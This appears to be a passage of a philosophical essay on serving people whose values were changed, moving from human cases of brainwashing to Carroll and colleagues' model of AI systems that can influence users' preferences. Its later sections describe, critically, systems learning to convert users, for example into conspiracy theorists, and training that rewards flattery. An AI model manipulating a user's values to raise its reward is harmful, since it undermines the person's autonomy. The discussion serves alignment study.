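Pettigrew's earlier work suggests a compromise. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which introduces the ideas of his 2019 book, he describes someone deciding whether to have a child as acting on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. Future selves count because they will have to live with the decision, and past selves may count because they made sacrifices that put her where she is. She may be allowed to give her present values a bit more weight. The value of an outcome is then a weighted sum of how her selves value it.

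Suppose the earlier Beth would rate selling the cottage at −6 and the present Beth rates it at +4. With equal weights the sum is −1 (half of −6 plus half of 4), so Ruth keeps the cottage. If the present Beth gets two thirds of the weight, the sum is about +0.7, and Ruth sells. The decision therefore depends on the weights. If Ruth also counts the Beths of the next thirty years, most of whom will love philosophy because of what the brainwashers did, she in effect gives the dean's wishes much more weight.

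Ruth could give less weight to selves that somebody manufactured, but then she needs a view about which origins reduce a self's claim, and Frankfurt and Mele disagree about that. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) remarks that philosophers have discussed at length what changing values mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

### The values she would keep

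Ruth might instead tell each client the truth and serve whatever values the client still holds afterwards. This lets the client decide and doesn't bind her to her earlier values. However, if Sally learned the truth at noon, she could easily keep all of Chuck's values, and would then cancel the gift to the shelter without guilt. Beth's answer would depend on how Ann feels about mind control, since the dean had Ann's outlook copied into Beth.

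The same difficulty arises for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person nudged would judge it legitimate. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection to this test. If the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values changed.

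A helper who can't ask, or can't trust the answer, has to judge from outside. Ahlin (2018), in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, sets out when someone like a doctor may do so. He presumes that a person's desires are authentic. An observer may judge otherwise only with sufficient reason to believe that the person would disapprove of having the desire after informed, critical reflection. Two things together supply such a reason:

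- The desire comes from causes that are not normal to how the person is otherwise made up.
- It conflicts seriously with how her identity has developed and how she now sustains it.

Ahlin's central example is a real patient, a 40-year-old man who developed a sexual interest in children because of a brain tumour. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when the tumour did. Neither an alien cause nor a clash with the person's life is enough on its own to show that a desire isn't the person's own. A tumour could make a lifelong sugar addict want sugar, and the desire would fit her despite its alien cause. A man could also suddenly realise he has had a troubling desire all along, which clashes with his life but has no alien cause.

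Even together, the two signs sometimes give the wrong answer. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman of 90 who had been shy all her life and, at about 88, began to feel young, make jokes and flirt. She correctly suspected syphilis from an infection in her youth. She was enjoying herself and didn't want a cure, but she didn't want the disease to get worse either. Her new desires were alien and out of character, but she approved of them. Ahlin therefore limits his proposal to people who are known to want to live by prevailing social and moral standards, and to desires that are seriously undesirable by those standards.

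With this limit, the proposal helps Ruth surprisingly little. Hard work is not seriously undesirable by prevailing standards, so she may not judge Beth's devotion inauthentic on these grounds, even with the dean's signed confession. Sally's wish to kill is undesirable enough, but her case differs from that of the man with the tumour. He still wanted to live by ordinary standards, and joined a 12-step programme so that he could go home to his family, whereas the psychologists erased that wish in Sally. Ruth can judge Sally's wish to kill inauthentic if she applies the limit to Sally as she was yesterday, but she is then relying on Sally's earlier values after all.

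Ahlin allows that a desire may be inauthentic even when no observer is entitled to say so, and he doesn't claim that his is the only way to justify judging a desire inauthentic. He also thinks that such a judgment is never enough by itself to justify intervening. His caution suits a clinician who has to guess where a patient's wishes come from. Ruth knows what caused Beth's values, but she still has to guess what Beth would think of that cause.

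Some critics of nudging go further and deny that outsiders can ever reliably know a person's true preferences, or that such preferences exist. In *What I Really, Really Want*, Engelen and Ivanković reply that these objections would also undermine the way philosophers and ordinary people make sense of autonomy and authenticity. Ruth is better placed than most outsiders because she knows which night the preference changed and who changed it.

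### What the two versions share

Both versions of Sally want the mortgage paid and a leaking roof repaired, and both versions of Beth want the trust to be solvent and the sister to be well. If Ruth acts only on what both versions of a client want, she can keep the client's affairs in order without taking sides. Telling the client the truth gives her the chance to settle the rest.

The policy is less neutral than it looks, because Ruth's inaction also has effects. Doing nothing serves the earlier Sally's values if the gift to the shelter goes out automatically every month, but the present Sally's if the gift lapses unless Ruth renews it each January. Ruth needs some further reason to prefer one kind of inaction to another. The best one is probably that some choices are easier to undo. If Ruth keeps the cottage, Beth can still sell it next year, but if Ruth sells it, Beth may never be able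 to buy it back. Waiting can also close off options, though, as it would if the assistants Beth wants will take other jobs on Friday.

Telling the client may also achieve little. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) discusses people who rely on humanlike AI systems, including those under covert pressure and those who gradually hand over their decisions. A user under coercion may state her decision firmly, and one who has slowly outsourced her judgement may be content. Surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy, and disclosure alone can't solve the problem. Her autonomy depends on whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, telling people about the bias likewise did not prevent their attitudes from shifting.

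So Ruth should do more than send Beth a letter. She could suggest that Beth spend a month away from the department before any sale, and put her in touch with the friend who remembers why Beth used to go home at five. None of this would help with Sally, who would spend the month thinking about George. Ruth should tell Sally's family what has happened and warn George, even if Sally wants her to keep it confidential.

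If Ruth followed this policy for ten years, the earlier Beth would have a permanent veto over everything the later one wanted to change. The policy makes more sense at the beginning, when Ruth can hold off on whatever can't be undone, tell Beth the truth and help her think about it. As Beth reviews her devotion, using experience that the brainwashers didn't supply, Ruth should increasingly follow her present values. The case is harder if Beth refuses for ten years to think about the dean. Her devotion is no more autonomous than it was, but by then she has built a whole life on it. It seems better for Ruth to sell the cottage than to keep it for an earlier Beth who is never coming back.

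### A helper that can change her

Ruth's choices on Beth's behalf also affect Beth's values a little. If Ruth keeps the cottage, Beth may spend August with her sister and remember what she used to like about it. An AI system that talks to Beth every day could affect her values far more. If its developers train it on how satisfied she is, it may learn that changing what she wants, as the dean did, is easier than getting it for her.

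Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. Standard models of a decision-making system contain states of the world, actions the system can take, and one fixed reward function, which gives each action a numerical score for how good it is. They add the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can change the world, the person, or both, and if it changes her cognitive state, she may score the same action differently afterwards.

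Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who starts as his ordinary self. At each step, a system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. If it shows him them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to conspiracy theories. Converted Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to conspiracy theories. (Carroll and colleagues print these numbers for another example with the same structure.)

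The best two-step plan depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Plan | Bob as he is at each step | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing twice | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Show conspiracy theories twice | −100 + 100 = 0 | −100 − 100 = −200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

Plans that mix the two actions never score highest. If Bob's final self does the scoring, the system should convert him immediately. If Bob scores each step as he is at that step, leaving him alone scores higher over two steps but lower over three. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 points, while converting him earns 100, because he loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the next two. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no single way of acting is best according to every version of the person.

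They also prove a more general result for cases in which a single action changes a person permanently. A system that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will change her if it can get higher average scores from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one. Making it plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. For example, clickbait pleases a reader now but makes her distrust the site later, so a short-sighted system serves clickbait that a far-sighted one would avoid.

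### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. Besides the Bob and clickbait cases, they used one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek has the great ambition of becoming a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being one.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Where it fails |
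|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Converts Bob immediately |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Makes Derek an unhappy poet; keeps Bob converted if he starts that way |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Makes Derek an unhappy poet |
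| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, on condition that the system doesn't alter how she develops | Does nothing in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait; makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose as correct | Depends on their choosing well, and can still make Derek a poet |
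| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often does nothing |

Of the proposals, ParetoUD comes closest to acting on what the versions of the person share. It allows only actions that every version rates at least as highly as inaction, and from these it picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case and Derek's, that leaves only inaction. Real-time reward resembles serving present values, and initial reward resembles serving earlier ones. Proposals to serve what a person would want if she were better informed are a kind of privileged reward.

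Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. They also argue that common training methods resemble the riskier objectives. Training recommender systems on clicks is close to using real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained on people's comparisons of answers they have read, which is close to using final reward and so can favour answers that flatter or mislead the person judging.

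These are small invented cases, and the failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that every other objective would fail. The model also needs an inactive option for comparison, and that option isn't always easy to identify, as with Ruth's standing payments. On the other hand, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how every version of the person would score everything. Real systems would have to infer this from behaviour, which makes the problem harder.

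A defender of real-time reward might say that if the scores are right, Bob really is better off converted, and that if this seems absurd, ordinary Bob should have scored conversion much lower. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on adjusting them without end. Adding scores across time also assumes that one self's points are worth the same as another's.

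Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired but wants them when she is energised. Many people would accept nudging Diana but not converting Bob, although Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging her may be paternalistic. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, any rule that treats them differently must use something outside the model. An obvious candidate is the way each person's mind changes, which is also what the historicist says distinguishes Ann from Beth.

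The model also treats telling Beth the truth as just another action that may change her. In the first week, Beth would probably much prefer silence to a conversation that might end her love of philosophy. ParetoUD lets Beth as she is that week veto the conversation, so the system may have to keep the dean's secret. Ruth should tell her anyway, but her reason has to be that Beth is entitled to know, not that every version of Beth would prefer it.

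### Proposals since 2024

Later work mostly tries to identify which changes in a person are acceptable. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in someone's moral preferences, such as those that come from thinking a question through, and might ignore illegitimate ones. Developers need to understand what produced a change to tell which kind it is. This is right, but it leaves open whether Beth's evenings of reflection on implanted standards count as thinking a question through.

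Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, and argue that influence on people's preferences is neither avoidable nor bad in itself. They propose that a system should try to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against one another too much.
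- Reflective endorsement: she should not come to regret the course it took, judging by her preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence: it may shift her preferences only so far, and only so fast, compared with how they would develop under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it mustn't increase the factual errors that feed into her preferences.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

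Some of these limits would have done little to rule out what the dean did. The brainwashers removed the values that competed with philosophy, so Beth is more coherent than before, and she ends up endorsing what happened. Bounded influence would have ruled it out, because the brainwashers changed so much in one night. But if a helper arrives the following week and takes as its baseline how Beth would develop if left alone, the same limit protects the implanted ranking, and the helper is allowed to do very little to help her reconsider. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a problem of this kind. They say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course involves harm such as addiction or violence, and that helping her may then require intervening.

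Empowerment is the most useful of the five for Ruth and for any AI system in her place, because it gives a reason to keep the cottage while nobody knows what Beth will decide. Kanwal and Tran describe their limits as one possible set. They don't specify the baseline, how to measure a shift in preferences or how large a shift to allow, and they say that deciding which changes count as improvements requires further value judgments. For Beth, it matters a great deal whether the helper measures its influence from the week before the brainwashing or the week after.
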